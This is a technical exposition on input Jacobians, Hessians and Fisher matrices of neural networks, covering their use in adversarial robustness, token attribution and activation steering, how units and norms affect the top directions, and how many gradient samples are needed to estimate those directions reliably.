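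The correct label appears only in the second term. JᵀSJ therefore depends on the network's predictions but not on whether they are right.

### The input Fisher matrix

In statistics, Fisher information measures how strongly a probability distribution depends on a parameter. Treating the input as the parameter gives the input Fisher matrix

F = E[∇log p_y ∇log p_yᵀ],

where y is a class drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities and the gradients are with respect to the input. The cross-entropy loss for class y is −log p_y, so ∇log p_y = Jᵀ(e_y − p), where e_y has a 1 for class y and 0 elsewhere. The covariance matrix of e_y is diag(p) − ppᵀ, so

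F = JᵀSJ.

The first term of the loss Hessian is the Fisher matrix, and for a ReLU network the whole Hessian equals this term. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) describes the Fisher matrix as the variance of the logits' gradients under the predicted probabilities.

F also gives the distance that the predictions move. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions predicted at x and x + δ, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, then

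D ≈ ½δᵀFδ.

This also holds for smooth networks. In the loss Hessian, the factor p − e multiplies the logits' curvature. For the divergence, the corresponding factor is the difference between the new and old probabilities, which is zero at δ = 0, so the curvature term disappears. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) proves this for inner activations and bounds the error by B‖δ‖³/6, where B bounds the third derivative.

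### How confidence changes the Fisher matrix

With two classes, let p be the probability of the first and let g be the gradient of the margin z₁ − z₂. Then S = p(1 − p)[[1, −1], [−1, 1]], and

F = p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

The only sensitive direction is g, at any level of confidence. Confidence changes only the size of F, through the factor p(1 − p), which falls about 25-fold from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. For the earlier J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]], the top eigenvalue of F falls from 6.5 to 0.26, while the top direction remains (0.20, 0.98), the same as for the Jacobian of the probabilities. When F is averaged over many inputs, an input at p = 0.5 therefore has about 25 times the weight of one at p = 0.99 with the same margin gradient.

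With three or more classes, the top eigenvector of F can change with the probabilities even when J stays the same. Suppose the three logits equal the three inputs, so J is the identity matrix. With probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the top eigenvector is almost exactly (1, −1, 0)/√2. Swapping the last two probabilities changes it to (1, 0, −1)/√2, which is 60 degrees away. In both cases, moving along the eigenvector raises the logit of one likely class and lowers that of the other.

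Researchers sometimes replace the average over predicted classes with the true label, which gives the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. The average of this over a data set is C for the loss. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) notes that this "empirical Fisher" agrees with the true one if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Otherwise, the difference can be large. If a two-class network gives p = 0.99 and is right every time, the factor is (1 − p)² = 0.0001 instead of 0.0099.

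### Hessian-vector products and the Lanczos method

For large inputs, one can find the top eigenvectors of H from Hessian-vector products, Hv, without building the matrix. Differentiating the scalar ∇f · v with respect to the input gives Hv. Singla and colleagues credit Pearlmutter with showing in 1994 that computing Hv takes about as long as computing the gradient. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) treats each product as a measurement of how the gradient changes along one direction, so a few well-chosen directions can reveal a Hessian with a simple structure.

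Power iteration, which works for JᵀJ, can fail for H because the eigenvalues can have opposite signs. For the product example, starting from (1, 0), it alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) forever. The Lanczos method avoids this by keeping the earlier vectors:

1. Start with a random unit vector q₁.
2. Compute Hq₁, subtract its component along q₁, and rescale the rest to length 1. This gives q₂.
3. Continue in the same way, making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
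4. After k rounds, compute the eigenvectors of the small k-by-k matrix T with entries qᵢᵀHqⱼ. The entries of each eigenvector are the weights for combining the q's into an approximate eigenvector of H.

In the product example, two rounds give q₁ = (1, 0) and q₂ = (0, 1), and T has the correct eigenvalues, 1 and −1. For large matrices, the most positive and most negative eigenvalues usually converge first.

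*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) applies the method to images of 3,072 numbers each and compares the top eigenvectors with a pattern planted in the training data. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a vector added to a language model's activations. The loss is the negative log-probability of a chosen word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. With 12 prompts and 40 rounds, the computation took about 40 seconds per layer for models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

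Azizi and colleagues state that the JᵀSJ term typically dominates this Hessian. High confidence alone would not ensure this, because as the target word's probability approaches one, S shrinks at the same rate as the weights pₖ − eₖ in the other term. Azizi and colleagues also use the directions with the smallest |λ|. These are harder to find because eigenvalues near zero lie in the middle of a spectrum with both signs, and 40 rounds in about 4,000 dimensions cannot single out the flattest directions.

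### Do second derivatives change explanations?

A saliency map shows which pixels matter most to a classifier's prediction, and many such maps use only the gradient of the loss. Singla and colleagues tested whether adding the Hessian would change them. They looked for the image change Δ that maximises

g · Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ‖Δ‖²,

where g is now the loss gradient and λ sets the penalty on large changes. Without the Hessian, the solution is g/(2λ). With it, the solution is (2λI − H)⁻¹g, which stretches g towards the directions of high curvature.

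In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier, the two solutions differed noticeably when the classifier's confidence was low but were almost identical when it was high. The pattern was the same in a second network with smooth sigmoid units. The closed form made the Hessian practical to analyse, because factoring S as LLᵀ reduces the problem to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues. The full decomposition took about 4.2 seconds per image.

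To explain the agreement, Singla and colleagues proved that H becomes approximately rank one, with its top eigenvector parallel to the gradient, as confidence and the number of classes grow. The proof assumes that the other classes share the remaining probability equally. If there are c classes and each of these others has probability ε, S has one eigenvalue of about cε and c − 2 eigenvalues of about ε.

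S is close to rank one only in a limited sense. With 1,000 classes, its top eigenvalue is about 32 times the square root of the sum of the other squared eigenvalues, but only half the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the effective rank of S is about 2. If just three other classes share the remaining probability, the ratio of 32 falls to 2.8. Multiplying by J on both sides can change the spectrum further.

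The experiment doesn't distinguish this theory from a simpler explanation. It uses a λ equal to half the top eigenvalue of H plus a constant. As confidence rises, H shrinks towards zero but the constant doesn't, so the solution approaches a multiple of g whatever the eigenvectors of H are.

### Curvature and robustness

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it, and adversarial training trains the network on such images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how this training affects the input Hessian of the loss for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. At 100 test images, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and fine-tuning on adversarial images greatly reduced them.

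Their theory explains why curvature could help an attacker. Suppose the loss must rise by c to change the classification, and the gradient, of length s, points along the top eigenvector, with eigenvalue ν. The attack then needs a step r that satisfies

sr + ½νr² = c.

With s = c = 1, the step has length 1 if there is no curvature and 0.5 if ν = 4.

On CIFAR-10, the average absolute cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Some alignment is expected mathematically. For a two-class ReLU network within one linear region, the loss gradient and the top eigenvector are both parallel to the margin's gradient, so their absolute cosine is 1.

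To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, the researchers penalized the change in the gradient between an image and a nearby point chosen using the signs of the gradient. The penalty raised ResNet-18's accuracy under a 20-step attack from 0 to 36.3 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.9 to 81.2 per cent.

This supports a causal role for the penalty, but it doesn't separate the effect of curvature from that of slope. In the two-class formula, the top eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖g‖², where g is the margin's gradient, so reducing the network's first-order sensitivity also lowers the curvature of its loss.

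A comparison of attacks gives more direct evidence that the loss became more linear. Before adversarial fine-tuning, the network's accuracy was 38.0 per cent under a one-step attack and 0.2 per cent under a 20-step attack. Afterwards it was 61.0 and 56.9 per cent. If recomputing the gradient at each step barely helps the attacker, the gradient at the original image must already give most of the direction the attacker needs. More recently, *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the top eigenvalue of the input Fisher matrix in adversarial training.

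### Fisher matrices in language models

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the Fisher matrix to find which tokens in a prompt most affect a language model's prediction. For the model's final normalised activation, this matrix is W_UᵀSW_U, where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Let u₁ be its top eigenvector and Jₜ the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to the input vector of token t. The token's score, which they call Fisher Scope, is the length of Jₜᵀu₁. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens.

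This keeps only one term of a longer sum. If λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors at the final activation, the average effect of a small random change to token t is proportional to

λ₁‖Jₜᵀu₁‖² + λ₂‖Jₜᵀu₂‖² + …

Dropping the later terms could hide a token that acts mainly through u₂. But in a test on Llama 3.2 1B, including up to 256 terms improved the results only slightly.

For the main test, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20 per cent of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models and two data sets, one of passages whose last word depends on distant context and one of German–English translations. In 10 of the 12 combinations, their best method significantly outperformed the best established gradient method. Fisher Scope alone had a better average than the established methods in 11, but its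 lead was only 0.02 to 0.11 on scores of about 0.8 to 1.8. Replacing whole tokens is also a much larger change than the derivatives describe.

When one token has most of the probability, the top eigenvector of S contrasts it with the alternatives, so the Fisher Scope score should often resemble one based on that token's margin. This helps explain why Fisher Scope does so well without being given the correct token, which Liu and colleagues find surprising. The Fisher matrix adds more when several tokens are plausible, as when translating a phrase with no literal equivalent.

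*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the matrix for the opposite purpose, to change one feature of the output while disturbing the rest as little as possible. Let F be the Fisher matrix for a middle-layer activation, and let q be the gradient of a score for the feature, such as whether a verb ends in "-s". To raise the score by a fixed amount with the smallest change in the predictions, the activation should move along F⁻¹q instead of q. If F is [[100, 0], [0, 1]] and q is (1, 1), the best direction is (0.01, 1), which has only a small component in the first, highly sensitive direction. Moving along q would disturb the predictions about 25 times as much for the same change in the score.

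In practice F is nearly singular, so Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to F before inverting the sum. They computed F exactly for GPT-2 Small and approximated its effect for two models with 8 billion weights. Compared with moving along q, their method reduced the disturbance to unrelated words by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3 8B.

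## How units and norms decide which direction comes first

If one input of a network is a length and the other a temperature, finding the most sensitive direction requires comparing a change in centimetres with a change in degrees. The network doesn't determine how many degrees count as much as one centimetre. The Euclidean norm treats one degree and one centimetre as equal, so the most sensitive direction depends on the units.

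The earlier Jacobian J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]] illustrates this if its first input is a length in centimetres and its second is a temperature. Recording the length in millimetres divides the first column by ten, and recording it in decimetres multiplies that column by ten.

| Unit of length | Response to one unit of length | Response to one degree | Most sensitive direction, converted to (cm, degrees) |
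|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetre | 0.5 | 5 | (0.01, 1.00) |
| Centimetre | 5 | 5 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Decimetre | 50 | 5 | (1.00, 0.01) |

The network is the same in every row, but the top direction changes from almost entirely temperature in the first row to almost entirely length in the last.

### How C changes with the coordinates

Let the new inputs be x′ = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. A change of units makes A diagonal, and other choices of A mix the inputs. A step v in the old coordinates becomes Av in the new ones. The output must respond in the same way to both, so the new Jacobian is J′ = JA⁻¹. Averaging J′ᵀJ′ over inputs gives

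C′ = A⁻ᵀCA⁻¹,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then

C′(Av) = A⁻ᵀCv = λA⁻ᵀv.

When λ is above zero, Av is an eigenvector of C′ only if A⁻ᵀv is a multiple of Av, which means that AᵀAv is a multiple of v. Rotations satisfy this for every v because AᵀA is the identity matrix. Changing the unit of one input satisfies it only if v lies entirely along that input or doesn't involve it at all. So the new eigenvectors are generally not the old ones converted to new units.

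If λ is zero, the right-hand side is zero for any A, so the directions with no first-order effect are the same in all linear coordinates. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is also the same. The input Hessian H transforms by the same rule, H′ = A⁻ᵀHA⁻¹, which preserves how many of its eigenvalues are positive and how many are negative.

The sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues, however, depend on the coordinates. If C is invertible, setting A to the square root of C turns C′ into the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all equal. The effective rank and the top direction's advantage over a random one therefore depend on the coordinates too. With a single output, a suitable A can make any direction the most sensitive one, as long as the output responds to it at all.

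### Fixing the two lengths

To remove the ambiguity, one has to state how large each input step and each output change is. Let vᵀSv be the squared size of an input step v, and aᵀMa the squared size of an output change a, where S and M are symmetric matrices. (S here is not the softmax matrix of the earlier sections.) The most sensitive direction maximises

vᵀJᵀMJv subject to vᵀSv = 1.

Setting the derivative of vᵀJᵀMJv − λ(vᵀSv − 1) to zero gives the generalised eigenproblem

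JᵀMJv = λSv,

whose largest λ is the largest squared response. For many inputs, the average of JᵀMJ takes the place of the matrix on the left.

Factoring S as RᵀR and writing w = Rv turns this into an ordinary eigenproblem for R⁻ᵀJᵀMJR⁻¹, which is the matrix in the coordinates x′ = Rx. Choosing S is therefore the same as choosing coordinates. Power iteration needs only one extra multiplication by S⁻¹ in each round.

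Once we choose S, the units don't affect which direction comes first, as long as we convert S along with them. In the example, if one centimetre counts as much as one degree, S in millimetres is [[0.01, 0], [0, 1]], and the top direction, converted back to centimetres, is again (0.71, 0.71).

Some useful measures of size don't fit this form. Many adversarial attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel instead of the Euclidean length. For one output, the best small step then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, in the direction given by the sign of its derivative, so finding it doesn't require an eigenvector.

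### Measuring the input step

There are three common choices of S. In the table, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.

| Input length | S | Changes of coordinates that leave the answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | Identity matrix | Rotations |
| Standardised inputs | Diagonal matrix of 1/variance | New units for any input |
| Data covariance | Σ⁻¹ | Any invertible linear change |

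Raw coordinates make sense when all inputs share a unit and a change of a given size means the same thing for each, as when an attacker can alter any pixel. They are a poor choice for the solar-cell model of Constantine and colleagues, whose inputs are in amps or ohms or have no unit. One input, the diode's saturation current, never exceeds 0.00000022 amps, while another, the parallel resistance, ranges from about 94 to 375 ohms.

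They took the logarithm of the saturation current, then rescaled each input to run from −1 to 1. The top direction gave the short-circuit current a weight of 0.77 and the saturation current −0.42. If these weights are converted back to amps at the middle of the logarithmic range, the output is nearly five million times as sensitive per amp to the saturation current as to the short-circuit current. But the saturation current can't change by anything close to an amp.

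Rescaling each input by its range makes the ranking depend on the ranges chosen. The two resistances had weights of only −0.09 and 0.02, which Constantine and colleagues attribute partly to their relatively narrow ranges. If the slopes stayed the same, doubling the range of the series resistance would roughly double its weight. Constantine and Gleich also assume that all inputs have the same range, so their eigenvectors describe rescaled inputs.

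*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* is a good example of a study that specifies its coordinates. The model's direction head, a small output network, predicts a neutrino's direction of travel from a 256-number activation. The study subtracts each number's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on training data, and states that all its Jacobians are in these coordinates. The prediction is a point on a sphere of radius 1, so the length of a small change is the angle in radians.

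In these coordinates, one axis accounts for 98 per cent of the direction head's total squared sensitivity. This axis has absolute cosines of 0.62 and 0.52 with the first two principal components. Both results depend on the coordinates, because rescaling the inputs can change the cosine between two steps as well as the sensitivities. Using the same coordinates for the Jacobians, the principal components and the other directions at least makes the comparisons consistent.

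Standardising does not account for correlations between inputs, whereas S = Σ⁻¹ makes a step shorter when the inputs change together as they usually do in the data. Suppose f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The top direction is (1, 0) with standardised inputs, but with S = Σ⁻¹ it is proportional to Σ∇f = (1, 0.9), because x₁ rarely rises without x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 takes a step of length 2.3 if x₂ stays fixed, but only 1 if x₂ rises by 0.9. The top direction therefore has a large entry for x₂ even though f does not depend on it, so its entries do not measure each input's importance.

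### Measuring the output change

For a classifier or language model, let aᵢ be the change in the logit of class i, pᵢ its probability, and ā the average of the aᵢ weighted by those probabilities. The usual distances differ in how much they count unlikely classes:

| Output distance | Squared size of a small change |
|---|---|
| Logits | Σaᵢ² |
| Probabilities | Σpᵢ²(aᵢ − ā)² |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | ½Σpᵢ(aᵢ − ā)² |

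The divergence itself, in the last row, leads to the input Fisher matrix, up to the factor of one half. Logit distance counts every class equally, which can mislead when a language model's vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of tokens. For example, one step might raise the logits of 100,000 tokens by 0.1 each, where the tokens have a combined probability of 0.001, while another raises the logit of a single token with probability 0.5 by 1. The first step moves the logits 32 times as far, but the second has about 25,000 times the divergence.

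When a network's outputs are physical quantities, M can reflect how the prediction will be used. Zahm and colleagues give the example of a simulated diffusion process observed at two points. A user who cares more about the first point can count its squared error twice as much as the second's. When the output is the whole solution, they add its squared slope to its squared value, so changes that make the solution less smooth count for more. The directions they find depend on M as well as on the simulation.

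### A misleading output length in Gemma-4-31B

An unfinished exploration from 2026 shows how much the output length can matter. It computed the averaged Jacobian behind the Jacobian lens for the base version of Gemma-4-31B, Google's open language model. It then took singular vectors at each layer to find directions for steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it generates text.

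The final residual stream has about 5,000 numbers, called channels. The model's final normalisation multiplies each channel by a learned constant, the gain. The first version of the analysis left out the gain and multiplied the averaged Jacobian directly by the unembedding matrix. But some channels' gains are about 30 times smaller than others', so leaving out the gain can overstate the squared effect of those channels about 900-fold relative to the others.

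In that version, a few directions accounted for nearly all the variance, but steering along them had little effect. Including the gain removed those directions. It also changed how similar the layers were to each other, measured by how closely their averaged Jacobians agree on which combinations of logits they affect. With the gain included, the layers formed an early block, a long middle block starting around layer 25 and a short final block, much like the pattern Anthropic had reported for its own models. Removing just eight channels from the version without the gain produced roughly the same pattern.

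The gain is part of the network, so the chain rule requires including it whether or not the result resembles Anthropic's. The author's second correction is more a matter of judgement. Even with the gain included, the top directions in the early layers slightly raised the scores of very many tokens, many of which never appeared in the author's text sample, and this made the early layers look alike. The author concluded that the similarity was an artefact of measuring distance in logits, at least in Gemma, and suspected the same of Anthropic's early block but could not check.

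Kullback–Leibler divergence would give such tokens little weight, but a few extreme cases dominated its average. The replacement measure was the average of its square root, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the logit changes under the model's predicted probabilities. If this standard deviation is 1 in 99 contexts and 20 in another, that last context contributes 80 per cent of the average squared standard deviation but only 17 per cent of the average standard deviation.

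An average of square roots does not have the form vᵀCv, so the direction that maximizes it is not an eigenvector. A numerical search for each direction, run from three starting points, gave three almost identical results in the middle layers.

The author describes two directions from layer 30 in detail:

- Adding the first direction favoured British spellings and words of personal judgement, such as "doubtless". Subtracting it favoured business language, such as "leveraging". Given a passage about an English village, the model continued with the lords of the manor in one case and new homes and businesses in the other.
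- Adding the second favoured casual and childlike words, such as "yummy", while subtracting it favoured academic and legal ones, such as "concomitant". With strong steering, a tenancy agreement banned pets "no matter how cute they are".

These examples suggest that the new measure finds directions with broad effects on style and content. They are weak evidence that it finds the strongest ones, because the author chose two directions, interpreted sample texts by eye, and reported no comparison with random directions of the same length. The author estimates that the analysis is perhaps 30 per cent finished, and the section on interpretation is mostly unwritten.

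### The Local Interaction Basis

The generalised eigenproblem can also be applied between neighbouring layers. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) does this to look for the units of a network's computation. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and principal components can include directions that later layers ignore. The method is meant to find directions that affect the next layer and interact with as few of that layer's directions as possible.

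Their method starts at the last layer, where it uses the principal components, and works backwards. At each earlier layer, it takes these steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation, rotate to the principal components and drop those with almost no variance.
2. Rescale the rest to variance 1.
3. Compute the Jacobian from these rescaled activations to the next layer's new coordinates at every data point, and average JᵀJ.
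4. Rotate to the eigenvectors of this average, drop those with eigenvalues near zero and multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Steps 1 and 2 amount to setting S = Σ⁻¹. Step 4 determines M for the previous layer, because a change in one layer is then weighted by its average effect on the next. At a single data point, singular vectors give the sparsest possible interactions, since each input direction affects only one output direction. Bushnaq and colleagues did not prove that this holds for a whole data set.

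They compared the method with principal components on two small tasks. For the first, adding two numbers modulo 113, they trained five small transformers. Between the attention layer and the following block, about 14 principal components seemed to have no later effect, compared with 3 of the new directions. The new basis needed fewer connections than principal components to keep 99.9 per cent accuracy across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the next block in only three. Its directions were not consistently easier to interpret.

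The second task was classifying CIFAR-10 images with small networks that were right less than half the time. Here the new basis always needed fewer connections, about 25 between each pair of layers. In each layer, a single direction separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several. Setting that direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This result supports the interpretation of the direction, but the method can't be used to improve the classifier because it requires the true labels.

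The method did not carry over to language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions mostly tracked a token's position in the text, and principal components gave very similar results. Most of the other directions the researchers examined had no clear meaning. With either the new basis or principal components, they could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight and inconsistent advantage. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, the new basis was consistently sparser but not easier to interpret.

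In their tests, Bushnaq and colleagues found little difference between measuring effects on the final layer and measuring them on the next layer. In one of the addition networks, the two versions needed 131 and 133 connections across attention, and both needed 82 across the following block.

The problem is probably that the method assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. A language model may represent many more features than that, along overlapping directions, with only a few active at a time. If so, no choice of S and M can give every feature its own axis, because a generalised eigenproblem in d dimensions has only d independent eigenvectors.

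*The Local Interaction Basis*, Apollo Research's summary of its own work, calls the results mostly negative and suggests relaxing this assumption. A reader asked in the comments whether saturated softmax functions had hidden important effects by making the gradients vanish. The reply was that gradients taken along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

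Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) argues more broadly that methods that analyse each layer's activations in isolation tend to find patterns in the activations instead of the features that the network uses to compute. This criticism applies less to the Local Interaction Basis because it includes the Jacobian to the next layer, but it still uses the covariance of the activations to measure length in the input space. Two networks with the same Jacobians can therefore have different top directions if their activations vary differently.

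## Number of samples, dimension and the reliability of the top directions

C is an average over the whole sampling distribution, but in practice one has gradients at only N inputs. The average of their outer products, Ĉ, differs from C by chance, and its eigenvectors differ from those of C. Sampling is the only source of error if the network is fixed, automatic differentiation gives exact gradients, and the inputs are drawn independently from the sampling distribution. The number of gradients needed depends on the gaps between the eigenvalues of C and on how many directions share the sensitivity.

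### Bounding the error in two steps

Constantine and Gleich assume that no gradient is longer than some number L. They first bound the error in C with a matrix Bernstein inequality. Bernstein's original inequality concerns the average of N independent random numbers of limited size, and it shows that the probability of a large error falls exponentially with N. The matrix version does the same for random matrices, which here are the outer products of single gradients. The size of the error, ‖Ĉ − C‖, is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference. For small ε,

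P(‖Ĉ − C‖ ≥ ελ₁) ≤ 2d exp(−3Nλ₁²ε²/(8ν²)),

where ν² measures how much the outer products vary from input to input. Since d appears only in front of the exponential, N seems to need to grow only as fast as log d.

The second step turns an error in the matrix into an error in its eigenvectors. Let n be the number of leading eigenvectors to keep. If the error in C is at most ελ₁, and ελ₁ is at most a fifth of the gap λₙ − λₙ₊₁, then

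distance between the true and estimated subspaces ≤ 4λ₁ε/(λₙ − λₙ₊₁).

This distance is the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces. It is 0 if they coincide and 1 if some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other.

### Why the gap matters more than the eigenvalues

Suppose C = [[1, 0], [0, 0.98]] and sampling adds 0.02 to both off-diagonal entries. The top eigenvector of the estimate Ĉ is then 32 degrees away from the true one. If the second eigenvalue were 0.1 instead of 0.98, the same error would turn the top eigenvector by only 1.3 degrees. The top eigenvalue of C is 1 in both cases, so you can't judge from its size whether to trust the estimated direction.

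Despite the 32-degree error, the network is almost as sensitive to the estimated direction as to the true one, because every direction in that plane has a mean squared derivative between 0.98 and 1. The error matters for interpreting the direction, since another sample could give a quite different one. The plane may be reliable even when neither eigenvector is. Constantine and Gleich point out that a two-dimensional subspace is easier to estimate than a one-dimensional one if the gap after the second eigenvalue is larger than the gap after the first.

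The bound depends on the size of the gap relative to λ₁, so weaker directions are harder to guarantee. If the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.01, the gap after the first is 99 and the gap after the second is 0.99. The same guarantee for the first two directions together takes 10,000 times as many gradients as for the first alone, because ε must be 100 times smaller and N grows as 1/ε².

The gap needed also depends on the task. Constantine and colleagues note that approximating f over its whole domain may require a much larger gap than estimating its average or range.

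### The sampling rule and the bootstrap

Nobody knows L, ν or the true eigenvalues in advance. Constantine and Gleich therefore suggest a rule of thumb,

N = αk log d,

where k is the number of eigenvalues to examine, α is between 2 and 10, and the logarithm is natural. For ten eigenvalues and the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, the rule gives between 161 and 803 gradients.

To judge the result, they use the bootstrap, which treats the sample as if it were the whole population:

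1. Compute Ĉ from the N gradients, along with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
2. Draw N gradients at random from the same set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors again.
3. Repeat step 2 between 100 and 10,000 times.
4. Plot the range of each eigenvalue over the repetitions and look for a large gap between neighbouring ranges. Keep the eigenvectors above the largest gap.
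5. Measure the distance between the original subspace and each repeated one. Distances near 1 mean that the subspace is unreliable.

If no gap appears among the first k eigenvalues, Constantine and colleagues advise looking for another kind of structure in the function. They also warn that the bootstrap ranges are biased and that the bootstrap can't reveal regions the original sample missed. They redraw the plot of f(x) against w₁ · x with the top eigenvector from each bootstrap repetition, which shows how much the uncertainty in w₁ blurs the trend.

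The bootstrap is meant for engineering simulations that are too slow to run again. A neural network's gradient usually takes one reverse pass, so computing more gradients is often better than bootstrapping.

### A test with 28 gradients

Constantine and Gleich tested the procedure on f = ½xᵀAx, with ten inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The gradient is Ax and each input has variance 1/3, so C is exactly A²/3. They used three versions of A, and in the first the eigenvalues fell at a steady exponential rate. The second had a larger gap after the first eigenvalue, and the third had one after the third eigenvalue.

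With k = 6 and α = 2, the rule gave 28 gradients. The estimated eigenvalues were close to the true ones in all three versions, and both larger gaps were visible. The subspaces above those gaps were the most accurate. In the third version, the three-dimensional subspace was more accurate than the one- and two-dimensional ones.

They then replaced the exact gradients with finite differences, using steps h of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. Eigenvalues smaller than h were less accurate, and coarse steps produced large gaps that the true spectrum did not have.

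These false gaps arise because, for the quadratic, a finite difference in input i overestimates the derivative by ½hAᵢᵢ at every point. On average, this error adds (h²/4)aaᵀ to C, where a is the vector of A's diagonal entries. Suppose a has length 1, h is 0.1, and two of the small eigenvalues are 0.0001 and 0.00001. The error then adds 0.0025 along a. If a lies in the plane of the two corresponding eigenvectors, one eigenvalue rises to at least 0.0025 while the other stays at or below 0.0001, so their ratio grows from 10 to at least 25.

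More inputs don't remove this error, because it doesn't average out. Gradients from a poorly fitted substitute for the network have the same problem.

### Where the dimension hides

Holodnak, Ipsen and Smith (2018), in *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces*, removed d from the bound altogether. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in C is at most ελ₁ if

N ≥ (8/(3ε²)) · (L²/λ₁) · ln(4r/δ),

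where r is the effective rank of C. They conclude that sampling can be efficient even with many inputs, provided that f is smooth enough for L²/λ₁ to be close to 1.

But L² is at least the mean squared length of the gradient, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, or rλ₁. Therefore

L²/λ₁ ≥ r.

The number of gradients that the bound requires thus grows at least in proportion to the effective rank, which can be as large as d. Smoothness in the ordinary sense doesn't guarantee a small effective rank. The earlier example ‖x‖² is very smooth, but its r equals d. L²/λ₁ equals 1 only if every gradient is the same vector up to sign. If the gradient is also continuous and the inputs fill a connected region, f must be linear.

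The rule N = αk log d leaves this factor out. Constantine and Gleich's own theorem for estimating the kth eigenvalue to within a fraction ε has L²λ₁/(λₖ²ε²) in place of αk. If r is 280 and ε is 0.5, that expression is at least 1,120, while αk is between 20 and 100 for k = 10. The rule is reasonable for simulations in which a few directions dominate, but it fails when the sensitivity is spread across many directions.

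At the other extreme, the number of samples needed may not depend on the input dimension d at all. *Learning the subspace of variation for global optimization of functions with low effective dimension* (2024) covers active subspaces of exact low-rank functions. If f depends on only five linear combinations of its inputs, every gradient lies in the same five-dimensional subspace. Any five linearly independent gradients span that subspace exactly, whether d is ten or a million. The order of importance of directions within the subspace still has to be estimated.

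Networks with several outputs can also need fewer inputs, because each input supplies m gradients. The Bernstein argument also applies to JᵀJ if L is the largest singular value of J over all inputs. L²/λ₁ then only has to be at least r/m. For f(x) = x, a single input gives C exactly, even though r equals d.

### An estimate from the effective rank

We can roughly estimate how accurate the top direction will be by splitting each gradient into a part along the true top direction w₁ and a remainder perpendicular to it. The part along w₁ has mean square λ₁, and the remainder has mean squared length (r − 1)λ₁, which is the sum of the other eigenvalues.

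The estimated direction is a weighted sum of the N gradients. Suppose its weights match how strongly each gradient points along w₁, and scale them so that their squares add up to 1. The parts along w₁ then reinforce each other, and their sum has a squared length of about Nλ₁. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, the squared length of their sum stays near (r − 1)λ₁. The angle between the estimated and true directions therefore satisfies

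cos² ≈ N/(N + r − 1).

With as many gradients as the effective rank, the cosine is about 0.7. A cosine of 0.95 takes about nine times the effective rank.

This estimate is optimistic, because the actual weights also adapt to chance similarities among the remainders. The estimate agrees with a result in *The Statistics and Mathematics of High Dimension Low Sample Size* for a few strong directions against a weak background. In that setting, the accuracy depends on d divided by the product of N and the strength of the direction. When this ratio converges to a nonzero constant, the estimated eigenvector lies on a cone around the true one, at a fixed angle to it.

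The effective rank r can't be computed directly from the sample. Ĉ has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, so its effective rank never exceeds N, even if r is 10N.

### 300 gradients in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose the gradients of a function of a CIFAR-10 image have 3,072 independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance 1. C is then the identity matrix, so the function is equally sensitive in every direction. Under the sampling rule, 300 gradients would be enough to examine ten eigenvalues.

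The true eigenvalues are all 1, but Ĉ has only 300 nonzero eigenvalues, which sum to about 3,072 and so average about 10.24. Chance similarities among the gradients spread them between about 4.8 and 17.6. The upper edge is (1 + √(d/N))², which here is (1 + 3.2)².

The structure in Ĉ's spectrum comes entirely from the sample size. The top direction appears 17.6 times as sensitive as an average one, the eigenvalues drop to zero after 300 directions, and the effective rank is 174 when the true value is 3,072. In general, the top eigenvalue of Ĉ is biased upwards, because its eigenvector is the direction with the highest measured sensitivity on that particular sample.

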